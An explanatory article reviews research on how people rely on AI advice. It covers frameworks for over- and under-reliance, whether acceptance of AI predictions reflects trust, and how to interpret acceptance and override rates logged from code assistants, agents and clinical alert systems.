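The same person counts as under-relying, then over-relying, then under-relying again as the ideal decision-maker is given more information. Researchers who report over- or under-reliance based on the level of reliance should therefore state what information they assume the ideal decision-maker has, calculate both bounds, and check whether the conclusion holds for each.

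The framework also assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's, so it does not suit numerical estimates, where people often settle on something in between. It cannot distinguish people who misjudge the AI from those who misjudge themselves. Either mistake could lead someone to follow the AI in the wrong cases, but the remedies differ.

### Reanalysing earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three experiments from 2019 to 2021. The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but the reanalyses show how the same data can support a different diagnosis.

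In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had crowd workers answer multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. The researchers chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that each could plausibly help the other. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendations. Others also saw explanations for its most confident answer, for its two most confident answers, or for one or two depending on its confidence.

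In every condition, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations made no detectable difference. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much, because people who saw them did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss. A designer relying on the original diagnosis might try to make people generally more cautious about the AI, whereas the reanalysis suggests giving them information about when it tends to fail. Participants had also achieved only a small part of the possible gain from combining their answers with the AI's, which the original finding of complementarity did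 not show.

Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment was a poor test of complementarity. Guo and colleagues found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by consulting the participants' answers. The rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline of always following the AI, and participants fell short of that baseline in every condition. Their shortfall is weak evidence that people are bad at combining their judgment with an AI's, because these participants had almost nothing useful to add.

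In Lai and Tan's experiment, participants who saw the AI's accuracy did better than those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its prediction. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but the group that saw the accuracy had a lower discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that knowing the accuracy helped people tell when the AI was the better source. It is not clear how, because the accuracy was the same for every review and didn't show which predictions were wrong.

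The third reanalysis covered the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, who asked people to predict re-arrests either before or after seeing a statistical tool's prediction. The two groups were about equally accurate. Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Making people commit to an answer first may therefore bring the amount of reliance closer to the ideal without helping them choose when to rely.

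These conclusions use the upper-bound benchmark, which assumes the ideal decision-maker knows things that participants could not have known. This probably exaggerates discrimination loss. The conclusions still held when Guo and colleagues checked them with grouped cases.

### Following the AI more without spotting its mistakes

Accuracy rose with adoption, for example, in a used-car experiment that Mishra and colleagues published in November 2026. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Each participant judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high, with the AI's prediction visible from the start. All the participants had bought or evaluated used cars, but not professionally. Three automotive experts had decided the correct answers.

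The researchers randomly assigned 60 participants to each of four displays. Everyone saw the AI's overall prediction. One group also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications, another saw a written explanation, and a third saw both assessments with an explanation for each. The figures in the table are shares of all decisions.

| What participants saw | Followed the AI | Overrode a correct prediction | Overrode a wrong prediction | Correct decisions |
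|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall prediction only | 64.9% | 24.2% | 10.9% | 61.8% |
| Separate assessments added | 70.0% | 20.9% | 9.1% | 63.1% |
| Explanation added | 68.9% | 21.1% | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| Both added | 74.1% | 17.0% | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Always following the AI, for comparison | 100% | 0% | 0% | 75% |

Mishra and colleagues count every correct final decision as appropriate reliance. By this measure, appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with the simplest display to 66.9% with the fullest. But participants accepted more of the AI's predictions overall, with acceptance rising from 67.8% to 77.4% for correct predictions and from 56.2% to 64.6% for wrong ones. The rise in appropriate reliance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they became better at deciding when to follow the AI.

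Under Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, when an AI is right 75% of the time, someone who cannot tell its correct predictions from its wrong ones gains half a percentage point of accuracy for each extra percentage point of adoption. Adoption rose by 9.2 points between the simplest and the fullest display, which alone would add 4.6 points of accuracy. Accuracy actually rose by 5.1 points, so better discrimination between correct and wrong predictions could explain only about half a point.

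Even with the fullest display, participants made about 8 more mistakes per 100 decisions than they would have by accepting every prediction. Across all four displays, they overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and more than two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They received no feedback on their answers, so they had little chance to discover that their overrides were usually wrong. They also had little financial reason to try harder, since everyone received £2.50 regardless of accuracy.

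The evidence for the individual features is weaker than the evidence for the overall pattern. Explanations raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points and the separate assessments by about 2, but only the effect of explanations was statistically significant in the planned one-sided test. The experiment could also have missed a small improvement in discrimination, since it included only 16 cars that the AI had judged wrongly, and each participant saw about four of them.

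Mishra and colleagues also did not record participants' initial answers or test a group without AI. They can therefore show that participants did worse than the AI alone, but not how much the AI helped them. Their data are also insufficient to calculate RAIR and RSR, or the losses in Guo and colleagues' framework.

People can do better when an AI's stated confidence helps them tell which of its predictions are right. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants worked with AI systems that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence tracked their correctness. The researchers scored this on a scale where 0.5 means confidence is no guide to correctness and 1 means every correct prediction comes with higher confidence than every wrong one. For each 0.1 increase in this score, participants' final accuracy was about 2 percentage points higher relative to the better of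 their own initial accuracy and the AI's. Complementarity was also more common with the higher-scoring systems. Because the systems were equally accurate, participants could not have gained this advantage just by following a more accurate AI.

The explanations in the used-car experiment described how the AI had reached its prediction, but gave participants little help in checking it. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is why explanations so often fail. In their example, an AI claims that a maze has a way out. If it draws the route, a person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. A list of the factors behind a prediction about a car or a defendant gives people no similar way to check the prediction. In the earlier experiments they reviewed, the only explanations that led to complementarity where confidence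 scores alone did not were those that helped people verify the answer.

### Outcomes or good bets

Scores that count accepted mistakes and rejected correct predictions judge people by how each case turned out. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and argue that it can count sensible decisions as mistakes. They propose strategy-graded reliance instead. Under this standard, people should accept a prediction when they can expect the AI to do better than they would, regardless of the outcome.

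In one example, two loan applicants have identical details. The AI predicts that both will repay, and a loan officer approves both. One repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, the officer relied on the AI appropriately in the first case and over-relied in the second, although nothing distinguished the applicants when the officer decided.

Trying to avoid over-reliance, in the sense of accepting wrong predictions, can make decisions worse. Suppose 100 loan applicants look identical, the AI predicts that all will repay, and 90 do. An officer who approves everyone accepts 10 wrong predictions. The officer can avoid those mistakes only by rejecting applicants at random, which turns away about nine good borrowers for each bad one.

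Outcome-based scoring is easier to carry out because researchers need only the predictions, the decisions and the right answers. They do not have to work out what each person knew or should have known. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, defends this approach as measurable by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

Bad luck also matters less when researchers compare groups. If they randomly assign people to two displays and use the same cases for both, each group faces the same unavoidable mistakes. A difference in the rate at which the groups accept wrong predictions can still show that one display helps people more. Bad luck matters more when someone uses that rate to judge a single employee or treats zero as an achievable target.

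One difficulty with strategy-based scoring is that researchers have to decide what information people should have used. Fok and Weld list several possibilities. People might consider only how accurate the AI has been in the past, in which case they should always follow whichever is more accurate, the AI or themselves, and can never achieve complementarity. They might also consider the details of the case, as photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Or they might consider the prediction itself. If an AI rarely gives false alarms but often misses problems, a person can accept its warnings and check the cases it clears.

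A strategy can also be reasonable and still give poor results if people misjudge their own accuracy or the AI's. Researchers must then decide whether to score people against what they believed or what was true. Guo and colleagues present their framework as a precise way to judge reliance by strategy, and they score people against the true probabilities. But scoring people against a benchmark that assumes perfect knowledge of who was right means judging them by outcomes. Only the version with grouped cases comes close to judging people by what they could have known.

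The disagreement matters in practice when the AI is much more accurate than the person. Raees and Papangelis write that people who follow an accurate system on everything are merely complying, even if they perform well. The same behaviour is appropriate by Fok and Weld's definition if people cannot tell when the system is wrong. But Fok and Weld do not regard it as meaningful oversight. They ask whether an AI that far outperforms people should work alone, since a person who accepts everything adds nothing to its decisions.

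Judging by outcome and judging by strategy give the same result when people could have detected the mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Both the outcome and the strategy were bad, because looking up the cases would have exposed the problem. No check would have helped with the defaulting borrower. Researchers can make outcome-based scores fairer by recording whether participants had the information and time to discover each mistake.

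Fok and Weld prefer to judge the human-AI team's performance, because even perfect reliance does not guarantee good decisions. They imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when the AI is right, and they sort the remaining images themselves. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, so they reach 82% and 55% with the AI's help. They rely on the AI equally well, but Avery is the better choice for sorting the images.

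Performance is the better measure for deciding whether to use a system, provided that researchers also test the AI alone. They also need the breakdown of overrides to decide how to improve the system. In the used-car experiment, the fullest display would have appeared from accuracy alone to help people judge the AI's predictions, but it mostly led them to accept more of them.

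## Whether adoption shows trust

The person in the worked example switches to the AI's answer in 58% of disagreements. Someone who switched in 80% of them would rely on the AI more. Some researchers infer greater trust from greater reliance and call adoption "demonstrated trust". Others object that trust is an attitude, and that people follow or override predictions for many reasons unrelated to trust.

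### The case for demonstrated trust

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes perceived trust, which researchers measure by asking people, from demonstrated trust, which they measure by observing what people do. Measures of demonstrated trust are based on the assumption that people use a system more often when they trust it more. The assumption has some support. Lee and See concluded from earlier research that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't.

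The main argument for using behaviour to measure trust is that a person who accepts a bad prediction can lose money or harm a patient, while a person who ticks "I trust this system" loses nothing if the system fails.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes a measure built on this idea. Participants received 100 points, which they could convert into money, and chose how many to send to an AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. Someone who sent 60 would finish with 130 points if the AI returned 90 of the 180 it received, but with 40 if it returned nothing. Participants knew that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, so they risked losing money by sending a large amount. The number of points sent is therefore better evidence of trust than an answer on a form, which puts nothing at risk,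 although people who sent more may just have been less bothered by losing points.

People can also fill in questionnaires without thinking. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to rate a fact-checking AI on ten statements, each scored from 1 to 5. Someone who ticked the middle option every time would score 30 out of 50. The experiment's three groups averaged between 32 and 34, which could reflect mild trust or a lack of interest in the questions. However, the researchers excluded 22 people who had failed more than one attention or memory check.

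Even careful answers can be hard to interpret. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) tested the most common trust questionnaire on 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated the systems. The questionnaire was designed as a single scale, but a model with separate scales for trust and distrust fitted the answers better. A single total could give the same middling score to someone who feels both strong trust and strong distrust as to someone who feels neither.

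### The case against

Questionnaires have weaknesses, but behaviour can also be a misleading measure of trust. Scharowski and colleagues warn that researchers who record only adoption may wrongly conclude that people trust the system, because trust does not fully determine reliance. They cite an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

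*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to research on programmers. Some of this research, including work by employees of companies that sell AI tools, treats a high acceptance rate for generated code as trust. Baltes and colleagues searched 2,670 recent papers from leading software engineering conferences and journals and found 58 that mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Only three defined the term, and only one used an established model of trust.

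These numbers show that software researchers often use the word "trust" loosely, but not how many equate trust with acceptance. The search also included papers in which trust was a side issue, and a missing definition matters less in those.

A stronger part of the critique is that when a programmer accepts faulty code, the consequences often fall on the colleagues who review it, the security team or the users. The fault may surface only after the programmer has left the company. Programmers can therefore risk very little by accepting code, which removes the main reason for measuring behaviour rather than using a questionnaire.

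Programmers may also accept an AI's code because they expect automated tests to catch errors. Baltes and colleagues call this "trust laundering", because programmers' confidence in the tests makes up for their weak trust in the AI. A high acceptance rate would then be evidence that programmers trust the tests.

Some philosophers argue that nobody can trust a machine, because a machine cannot betray anyone. In their view, adoption could show reliance but not trust. This objection has less force against Lee and See's definition of trust, which requires only an expectation that the system will help.

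### Adopting without trust

People often accept a prediction because checking it would cost more, on average, than accepting it unchecked. Suppose a clerk thinks an AI misreads one invoice in ten, and checking an invoice takes 50 cents' worth of time. If each misread invoice costs $2 to put right, accepting one unchecked costs 20 cents on average, so the clerk should accept them all. If each costs $20 to put right, that average rises to $2, and the clerk should check them all. A clerk who catches every error will then adopt 90% of the AI's readings instead of 100%, even though the clerk's opinion of the AI is the same in both cases.

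Time pressure has a similar effect because it leaves people less time to check the AI's predictions. Rules that make it harder to override the AI also have this effect. If a bank requires loan officers to justify in writing every departure from the AI's recommendation, a busy officer may accept recommendations she doubts.

People sometimes rely on an AI they don't fully trust because they have no alternative. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students about getting help from AI systems and from human experts. The students complained about the AI's accuracy, and one called it "terrible at math", but they still used it. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, partly because of social barriers to asking for help. A researcher who inferred trust from how often the students used each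 source would have ranked the two in the wrong order. Because the evidence comes from interviews, it shows that people can rely more on the source they trust less, but not how often this happens.

### Trusting and still overriding

People weigh their trust in an AI against their confidence in their own judgement. Suppose two radiologists both believe that an AI is right 85% of the time. One is 70% sure that a scan shows a tumour and the other is 95% sure. If the AI disagrees, only the first has good reason to switch, although they trust the AI equally. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) likewise lists trust, the system's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and people's experience with the system as influences on how much they depend on automation that is always present.

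Liability can also make people override a prediction they believe. A doctor may think an AI is probably right that a scan is clear, but order another test because she could be sued over a missed tumour. Her override shows that she considers a missed tumour much worse than an unnecessary test.

People also care how their use of AI looks to others. Almog (2025) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, using data from 449 freelancers in the United States hired through Upwork. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "truck". After choosing a category, they saw the AI's recommendation and could switch to it if it differed. All the workers knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

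The workers were paid $10 for the job and could be invited back to do it again for $20. A higher score from a human resources specialist improved their chances. Almog randomly assigned them to three groups. In the first, the specialist would see only how many of a worker's final answers were correct. In the second, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. In the third, the specialist would see both and be assured that all the workers had good track records. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be if they did the same task again with the AI's help.

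The second and third groups behaved almost identically, so Almog combined them:

| | Specialist cannot see reliance | Specialist can see reliance |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switches, as a share of all decisions | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switches, as a share of disagreements | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers switched less when the specialist could see their reliance, and their final answers were less accurate. Both effects were statistically significant. The small difference in first answers was not, although workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on those answers.

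Almog had assigned workers to groups at random and told them all the same thing about the AI's accuracy, so the lower adoption in the second and third groups probably doesn't mean that they trusted the AI less. Some may have taken the monitoring as a hint that the employer doubted the AI, but a simpler explanation is that they wanted to look good to the specialist.

In Almog's model, workers can reject an AI's answer even when they think it is more likely to be right than their own. If only accuracy counts, they should switch whenever they are less confident in their own answer than in the AI's. If they also expect a penalty for relying on the AI, they should switch only when the gap in confidence is large enough to outweigh it. Suppose a worker thinks the AI is 85% likely to be right and considers the penalty equivalent to losing 10 percentage points of accuracy. The worker will switch only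 if they are less than 75% sure of their own answer, so a worker who is 80% sure will keep theirs despite having more confidence in the AI's.

The extra overrides do not seem to have come from better judgment. Almog simulated cancelling a random 14% of the switches made by workers whose reliance was hidden. In the simulation, these workers' accuracy gain from the AI's help fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by workers whose reliance was visible.

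Workers had some reason to expect a penalty for relying on the AI. Almog later asked some returning workers to score the profiles of 20 others, and paid them more if they were matched with an accurate partner. They raised a profile's score by about one point for each extra percentage point of accuracy and lowered it by 0.36 points for each extra point of reliance. Three more switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one more wrong answer did.

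Assuring the specialist about the workers' track records did not help. Workers often said this raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. People may worry less about what an employer thinks of them if the employer has known them for years, but the experiment covered only a short job for a stranger.

### How closely questionnaires and behaviour agree

Whether people adopt an AI's predictions may be a poor measure of how much they trust it. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed research on automation in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the average correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low, so people who trusted the automation more did not necessarily depend on it more.

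The link between trust and adoption may be especially weak when people have another source of advice. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, participants screened X-rays with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Later in the task, whether they trusted the aid more than the person was not significantly related to which one they followed. This result doesn't rule out a link, but it provides no evidence that people followed the advisor they trusted more.

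#### The fact-checking experiment

Warren and colleagues found a stronger link. Each of their 208 participants saw eight claims, such as "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics", along with an AI's verdict on whether each claim was true and the AI's level of certainty. Participants could open two documents containing the evidence before choosing whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. The AI was wrong about half of the claims. Participants used its prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong.

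The participants then filled in the trust questionnaire. Across all of them, trust and use of the AI's predictions had a correlation of 0.425. This is a moderate link, in which differences in trust account for about 18% of the variation in how often people used the predictions. But Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations within each of the three groups:

| Participants | Correlation between trust and use of the AI's predictions |
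|---|---|
| All | 0.425 |
| Explanation of uncertainty | −0.35 |
| Explanation of verdict | −0.17 |
| No explanation | −0.35 |

A correlation can be positive overall but negative within every group, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. For this to happen here, some groups would need to have much more trust than others and also use the predictions much more, so that the differences between groups outweigh the negative relationship within each one.

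The three groups were too similar for differences between them to explain the positive overall correlation. Their average trust scores were 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 out of 50, and they used the AI's predictions in 52%, 58% and 54% of cases. The reported significance tests imply that differences between groups account for less than 1% of the variation in trust and less than 2% of the variation in use, which could add only about 0.01 to the overall correlation. If the correlations within the three groups were all negative, as reported, the overall correlation would have to be negative or very close to zero, so the published figures cannot all be correct.

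The overall figure of 0.425 is probably correct, because it matches the regression that Warren and colleagues report. The three negative figures average −0.29, which is also the overall correlation they report between trust and use of the evidence documents. Warren and colleagues may therefore have printed the correlations for evidence in place of those for the AI's predictions. Only the original data could confirm this, but the negative figures are not good evidence that trusting people follow an AI less.

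Even the overall figure is hard to interpret. Participants answered the questionnaire after the task, so their trust may have affected whether they used the predictions, but using the predictions may also have affected their trust. Some of the questions also ask whether people would act on the AI's information, which is close to asking about reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* lists the same ten questions under a heading that begins "Subjective reliance". This overlap could make trust and behaviour look more closely related than they are. But eight decisions measure a person's behaviour only roughly, which tends to weaken a correlation.

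#### Trust before the next decision

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, avoided the problem of timing by asking about trust before each decision. Their participants solved 30 problems in a row. For each, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 before the next problem. Sixty lay people answered science questions, half with an AI whose confidence matched its accuracy and half with an overconfident one. Twenty doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms.

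Srinivasan and Thomason compared the trust rating after one problem with whether the person switched to the AI's answer on the next, if the person and the AI disagreed. The correlations were between 0.80 and 0.95, far higher than in the fact-checking experiment. However, they were calculated from the average switch rate at each level of trust, not from individual people or decisions.

Averaging decisions at each trust level makes the correlation between trust and switching look much stronger. Suppose people switch 30% of the time when their trust is 0, 34% when it is 1, and so on up to 70% when it is 10. The correlation across the 11 averages is a perfect 1. But if each level has the same number of decisions, the correlation across individual decisions is only about 0.25, because some people switch and others don't at every level. Switching rises steadily with trust in this example, but a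 single switch would still be weak evidence of how much the person trusted the AI.

Trust affected the doctors' decisions but did not fully determine them. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that they had initially disagreed with, compared with 40% at other times. They still switched to about a third of these diagnoses despite their low trust. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower.

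These figures combine decisions from different doctors, so they don't show whether individual doctors became more willing to switch as their trust rose or whether some doctors were more trusting and more willing to switch throughout.

A later experiment shows that adoption can change among people who report similar levels of trust. Sixty people answered science questions with help from a small language model. For half of them, the model added an argument for its answer when their trust was below 5 and a reason to doubt its answer when their trust was above 8.

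| Trust before the decision | What the researchers measured | Without the added text | With the added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Correct predictions rejected | 65% | 44% |
| Above 8 | Wrong predictions accepted | 56% | 42% |

The added text may have changed how much people trusted the particular prediction they were shown. But low-trust participants in one group accepted more correct predictions, and someone who saw only that difference might have concluded that they had started with more trust in the AI.

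Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate people's trust ratings from their earlier interactions with the AI. The estimates from their five methods had correlations of 0.25 to 0.51 with the actual ratings, and no method detected very high or very low trust well. Most of the methods used the AI's accuracy, sometimes with its confidence or the person's own accuracy, rather than how often the person had switched. The results therefore don't directly test whether adoption reveals trust, but they suggest that a company would struggle to tell how much its users trust a tool without asking them.

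### When adoption is fair evidence of trust

Adoption is better evidence of trust when people bear the consequences of their own mistakes and can easily reject a prediction. It also matters whether they checked the prediction first. In the fact-checking experiment, 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim. If they then adopted the AI's prediction, the documents may have convinced them without their trusting the AI at all. Someone who accepts a prediction without checking it, despite having time to check and money at stake, is more clearly counting on the AI to be right.

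Comparing adoption between groups can be more informative than measuring a single adoption rate. Baltes and colleagues report an argument that behaviour may stand in for trust when researchers compare different ways of presenting the same advice. If people are randomly assigned to groups, differences in skill or confidence are unlikely to explain a gap in adoption. But Almog's study also assigned people randomly, and adoption changed because of who was watching. A comparison is evidence about trust only if the two versions do not also differ in effort, visibility or anything else that affects adoption.

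Researchers can reduce the number of other explanations by changing the experiment or recording more than the final decision:

| Other explanation | What researchers can do |
|---|---|
| The person already agreed with the AI | Record an initial answer |
| The person was very sure, or very unsure, of their own answer | Ask how confident they are before showing the prediction |
| Checking took too much effort | Record whether they opened the evidence and how long they spent on it |
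| They had no real choice | Let them decline the AI's help at no extra cost |
| Somebody else would pay for a mistake | Make their payment depend on the result |
| They were worried about how they looked | Tell them who will see their decisions, and keep this the same in every group |

Recording an initial answer can change the apparent link between trust and adoption, as it did in the overprescribing experiment.

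Researchers who want to know about trust should also ask participants about it, preferably before they decide whether to adopt a prediction. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item questionnaire, the S-TIAS, which is short enough to repeat during an experiment. Its scores changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. People may not act on that intention, so researchers still need to record behaviour. If they use the longer questionnaire that Scharowski and Brühlmann tested, they should score trust and distrust separately.

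For conversational tools, researchers may also have to interview users. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that a transcript records what a user writes next but shows little about their beliefs or later decisions. A user who replies "thanks" may believe the answer or may plan to check it elsewhere.

Collecting both adoption data and trust ratings helps researchers decide what to change. Suppose a hospital redesigns its diagnostic tool and doctors then accept more of its predictions. If their trust ratings also rise, while their workload and confidence in their own diagnoses stay the same, greater trust is a likely explanation. If only adoption rises, the hospital should find out whether the new design has made predictions harder to check or reject.

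## Reading acceptance and override rates from tools in use

Many AI tools log what people do with their output, so a company or hospital can calculate acceptance and override rates without running an experiment. The logs cover people doing their own jobs, whereas most experiments test lay people. But a log rarely includes the person's initial answer, often lacks the correct answer, and leaves out every case where the tool showed nothing.

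In such a log, the worked example would appear only as 84 acceptances and 16 overrides. A manager could not tell that the person had already reached 62 of the accepted answers alone, or that 13 of the acceptances and 9 of the overrides were mistakes.

Cases missing from a tool's log can matter more than those in it. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* describes a trial that gave British primary care clinics stethoscopes that use AI to check for signs of heart disease. The clinics did not diagnose significantly more heart failure overall, mainly because many doctors did not use the device consistently. A log of the device's readings would omit every patient on whom doctors did not use it.

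Logs can also miss overrides. Young (2026) points out in *Adoption Telemetry* that software can detect an override only by linking what a person did to what the AI produced earlier, and workplace systems often do not record that link. For example, a customer service worker might read an AI's draft reply, close it, and write a different reply in another window. The log would contain both the draft and the reply, but would not show that the worker had replaced one with the other.

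Companies can recover some of this information by hiding the tool's output in a random share of cases. A code editor could generate suggestions, hide them, and check how often programmers type the same thing anyway. With enough hidden cases, a company could use the formula that Berger and colleagues applied to control groups. A hospital would find this harder to justify, because some patients would lose the benefit of the tool.

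### Code suggestions

A code editor with an AI assistant shows suggested code in grey ahead of the cursor. If the programmer presses a key, usually Tab, the editor inserts the code and logs an acceptance. The programmer may have judged the code correct, or may have seen that it was nearly right and planned to fix it.

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 66,000 logged suggestions from 113 developers at a large technology company. The log recorded how much of each suggestion the developer accepted and any changes they made before the tool produced its next one. It did not track the code after that, so a suggestion still counted as accepted if the developer deleted it an hour later or a colleague rejected it in review.

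Developers who often edited accepted code were not noticeably more or less likely to accept suggestions. A developer's acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to how much accepted code they keep unchanged.

The share of suggestions that programmers accept also differs from the share of their code that the AI writes. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which programmers rejected about 70% of suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a widely used assistant. Baltes and colleagues quote GitHub's claim that Copilot wrote an average of 46% of its users' code in February 2023. Both figures can be true. If a programmer accepts three of ten suggestions, each ten lines long, and types another 35 lines, the AI has written about 46% of the file.

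#### What predicts acceptance

Jiang and colleagues compared accepted and rejected suggestions on more than 50 features. Developers accepted more suggestions if they had accepted many in the previous week or if they worked on a project where acceptance was common. They also accepted more when suggestions came less often and when the project's files had less code before the point of the suggestion. The length of the suggestion, its similarity to the preceding code, and the time of day made no meaningful difference.

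These results suggest that an acceptance rate depends heavily on who uses the tool and what they are working on. Jiang and colleagues interpret the effect of past acceptance as a feedback loop, in which satisfied developers come to trust the tool and use it more. Another possible explanation is that some developers write more routine code, which is easier to predict. The log data are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and they include no measure of whether the suggestions were correct.

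Developers whose suggestions took longer to appear tended to accept more of them, but the waiting time for each individual suggestion did not predict acceptance. Differences between developers or projects are therefore a more likely explanation than the one Jiang and colleagues suggest, which is that the model may write better code when it has more time. If it did, individual suggestions that took longer should also have been accepted more often.

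Acceptance was lower in newer versions of the editor. The company would not disclose which AI model produced each suggestion, but confirmed that newer editors generally had newer models. It thought acceptance was lower because the models' training data had fallen behind changes in the software libraries developers used. A manager who compared acceptance rates from two different months could mistake a change in the tool for a change in the developers.

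Jiang and colleagues used the strongest features to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion before the developer saw it. Their model was right 97% of the time, and they propose using it to hide suggestions that developers would probably reject. This could reduce interruptions, but it would also change what the acceptance rate means. Suppose developers would accept 30 of 100 suggestions, and a filter hides 40, including 4 that they would have accepted. They now accept 26 of the remaining 60, so the acceptance rate rises from 30% to 43% even though they accept less code. To find out what the filter wrongly hides, the company would have to show developers a random sample of the suggestions it would otherwise hide.

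#### Chat and agents

Programmers also ask for code in a chat window, where it is less clear what to count. One reply might contain three blocks of code. The programmer copies the first, retypes the second with changes, and asks for a new version of the third. Depending on the counting rule, the acceptance rate for that reply could be 33%, 67% or 100%.

Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, mention this difficulty in explaining why they did not use acceptance rates to measure trust, though their main reason was that trust is distinct from behaviour. They instead surveyed 71 computer science students before a lecture on Copilot, just after it, and again after a ten-day project. Average trust rose, but after the project the students also stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do some of the work, and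 an acceptance rate could not have captured both views.

For agents, the acceptance rate also depends on whether requests or tasks are counted, because agents carry out many steps and ask for permission along the way. A programmer might approve 11 of an agent's 12 requests, then discard the finished work. The acceptance rate would be 92% counted by request and 0% counted by task.

Users who face repeated requests may also pay less attention to what they approve, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Approving a plan is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked the code that follows.

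Young proposes recording whether an agent finished each piece of work without review, a person reviewed and accepted it, a person overrode it, the agent passed it to a person, or someone abandoned it. The same result can be good or bad depending on the system. For example, unreviewed work is a success if the designers intended the agent to work alone, but a failure if they required a review. Young has not tested the scheme on real data, and using it would still require the missing records that link the agent's output to what people did later.

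### When doctors override alerts

Hospital software often warns doctors about a prescription, for example because the dose looks too high or the patient has an allergy. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules rather than machine learning. They are still useful for understanding overrides, because reviewers can check the patient's record and judge whether the doctor was right to override the alert.

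Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Across the studies, doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Studies with similar override rates could differ widely in how many overrides were judged appropriate. In one study, doctors overrode 82% of drug-allergy alerts, and reviewers judged 96.5% of those overrides appropriate. In another, doctors overrode 78% of alerts about patients' kidneys, but reviewers judged only 29% of those overrides appropriate.

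In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers checked 300 overrides of the kidney alerts against written criteria and the patients' records. They knew that some of the doctors might override alerts often, but they didn't know any individual doctor's rate, so it was less likely to influence their judgment. However, two-thirds of the sample came from the group with high override rates, so the 29% figure may be too low for doctors in general.

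#### Overrides that the log missed

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed 382 alerts from the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged whether each alert was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor had responded appropriately.

| Alert | Doctor followed it | Doctor overrode it | Unclear |
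|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the patient | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Not relevant | 8 | 340 | 6 |

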